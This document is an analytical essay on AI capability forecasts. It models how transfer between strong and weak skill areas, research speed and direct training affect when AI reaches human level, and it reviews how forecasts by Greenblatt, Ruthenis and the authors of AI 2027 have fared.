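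Greenblatt explains in his essay for Redwood Research that his forecasts have long tails on the late side. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and the delays accumulate. He expects growth in computing power to slow within about three years because of limits on chip production or investment, so if AI research isn't automated before then, it may take much longer. In the spring, his medians for parity in AI research and for an AI that beats top experts were about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was about 1.75 years, assuming parity came before 2035. He also thinks the lag would be shorter if parity came early, which reduces the expected wait further.

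Subtracting one published date from another will therefore usually overstate how long a forecaster expects ordinary gaps to last after AI research is automated. On Greenblatt's August view, for example, a bookkeeper who learned that AI research had been automated, even in 2029, should have expected about a year to pass before AI could do her job better than she could.

### How much transfer changes the date

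None of these forecasts gives a figure for transfer, though all of them depend on it. A simple calculation shows how much. Suppose that a weak field is *G* points below a human standard, that strong fields gain *s* points a year, and that each point gained there brings *t* points in the weak field. If nobody trains for the weak field directly, the gap closes in

*T* = *G* / (*t* · *s*)

years. Take a gap of 15 points and strong fields that gain 15 points a year. With transfer of 0.2, the weak field gains 3 points a year and needs 5 years. With transfer of 0.5 it needs 2 years, and with 0.8 it needs 1.25 years. If AI then made the strong fields improve twice as fast, all three times would halve, but the field with weak transfer would still need two and a half years.

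Direct training adds its own gain, *d* points a year:

*T* = *G* / (*t* · *s* + *d*)

If transfer is 0.2 and direct training adds 7 points a year, the weak field gains 10 points a year and catches up in 1.5 years. Without direct training, transfer would have to be about 0.67 for the field to catch up in the same time. A forecaster who expects little transfer can therefore still expect the gap to close quickly, if developers have a reason to work on that field and a way to grade the results.

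Real scores don't share a common scale, so nobody can do this calculation with them. A rise from 40% to 55% on a bookkeeping test may take far less improvement than a rise from 80% to 95% on a mathematics test. Epoch's capability index doesn't solve this, because it has no fixed human level. Time horizons are more comparable because they use human working hours, but an hour of bookkeeping and an hour of theorem-proving may be hard for a model in very different ways.

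The value of *t* probably isn't constant either. Early training in mathematics might teach a model to check its work, which helps in every field, while later training teaches it to prove theorems about prime numbers. Transfer would then weaken as the model got better at mathematics. Transfer could instead grow if training in more fields made models better at learning new ones.

### How earlier forecasts have done

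*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 2025) is the clearest forecast of weak transfer. It predicted that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalise beyond fields where answers are easy to check. Ruthenis expected models to become reliable tools for certain fixed tasks and to fail outside them. He thought human-level AI would need a different approach, which was roughly 5 to 15 years away.

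Ruthenis was too pessimistic about mathematics. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, which was probably a little early, since they reached nearly full marks on its hardest tier in September 2026. But he didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to mathematics being "solved", and he said that if it was, his other predictions might be invalid. In November 2026, *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Models have come much closer to solving mathematics than Ruthenis expected, but they have not solved it in every sense. In August, Patel could find no case where they had created a major new theory.

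That doesn't refute his main claim, because work in mathematics is easy to check. The evidence from other fields is mixed. He wrote that software agents break down once a program becomes complex enough, but by spring 2026 Greenblatt's agents were doing months of useful work on large programs. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen fast, though developers may have trained for that kind of work. In support of his claim, *AI #196* describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing. GPT-6.2 Astra, which *AI #197* judges to be smarter but less useful in many ways, is also uneven in the way he predicted.

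Ruthenis also expected the case for other views to collapse by the end of 2025, but it didn't. It is too early to check his forecast that models will still be only tools in the 2030s.

The best-known forecast on the opposite side is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level in mid-2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but were never the whole team's shared best guess.

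AI 2027 has predicted the speed of AI research well. Rodriguez points out that a speed-up of the size METR found doesn't happen in the scenario until early 2027, so real progress may be a few months ahead of the forecast. AI 2027 has been less accurate about the length of tasks that models complete in real work. According to Naam, models have an 80% success rate on research tasks of about 16 minutes within OpenAI and 9 minutes within Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimated the length of such tasks by a factor of more than 100.

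Some of that difference comes from how people measure tasks. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular program may be up to ten times as fast. The scenario includes a warning that real work might differ from benchmarks. A factor of 100 is less than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam finds that the distance is growing. If he is right, the delay will be longer than two years, though nobody can yet say by how much.

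Kokotajlo has a good record from before AI 2027. In 2021 he published a blog post describing the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten judges that he got most of it right. He expected American chip export controls and an AI win at the board game Diplomacy later than 2022, when both happened, and he predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not materialise. The assessment is friendly, since its author volunteered for Kokotajlo's project. Kokotajlo's later forecasts have moved a lot. His median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 around the start of 2026 and mid-2028 in April, and by November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

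Greenblatt has underestimated AI at least twice, first on easily checked software tasks and then on how much it would speed up research in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. So in easily checked fields, forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it. There is no comparable record for law, sales or management, because few people made precise forecasts about them and there were few tests that could have been used to score them.

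### Which inputs move the answer most

The transfer formula can also show which uncertainties matter most. The table starts with a gap of 15 points, strong fields that gain 15 points a year, transfer of 0.5, no direct training and no waiting. With these inputs, the gap closes in 2 years. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | Range | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from strong fields | 0.2 to 0.8 | 5 to 1.25 |
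| Speed of progress, compared with the period before October 2025 | 1.3 to 3 times | 1.5 to 0.7 |
| Gain from direct training | 0 to 15 points a year | 2 to 0.7 |
| Distance to the human standard | 15 to 45 points | 2 to 6 |
| Time spent waiting on the world | 0 to 4 years | 2 to 6 |

Only the range for speed comes from a measurement, METR's estimate for well-specified tasks at Anthropic. The other ranges are invented, though not extreme. Transfer matters more than speed here, even though the November debate was almost entirely about speed. Making research 2 times as fast instead of 1.4 changes the time by a few months, while having strong instead of weak transfer changes it by almost four years.

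How far AI is from the human standard depends partly on how that standard is defined. A firm that wants help with routine invoices needs AI to improve less than one that wants to replace its chief accountant. Different definitions explain some of the disagreement between the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and people who expect major change in 2027.

Two further inputs don't fit into the table. One is the discovery of a much more sample-efficient way to learn, which would raise transfer, make direct training cheaper and shorten the wait. The other is policy. Greenblatt's spring forecasts mostly leave out aggressive measures to slow AI down. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in September Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. An agreement to pause the strongest models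 would delay closing the gaps that need better models, but developers could still train existing models for bookkeeping.

The uncertainties compound when several inputs change together. The 15-point gap closes in about five months if transfer is 0.8 and progress is 3 times as fast, but it takes nearly eight years if transfer is 0.2, progress is 1.3 times as fast and there are four years of waiting.
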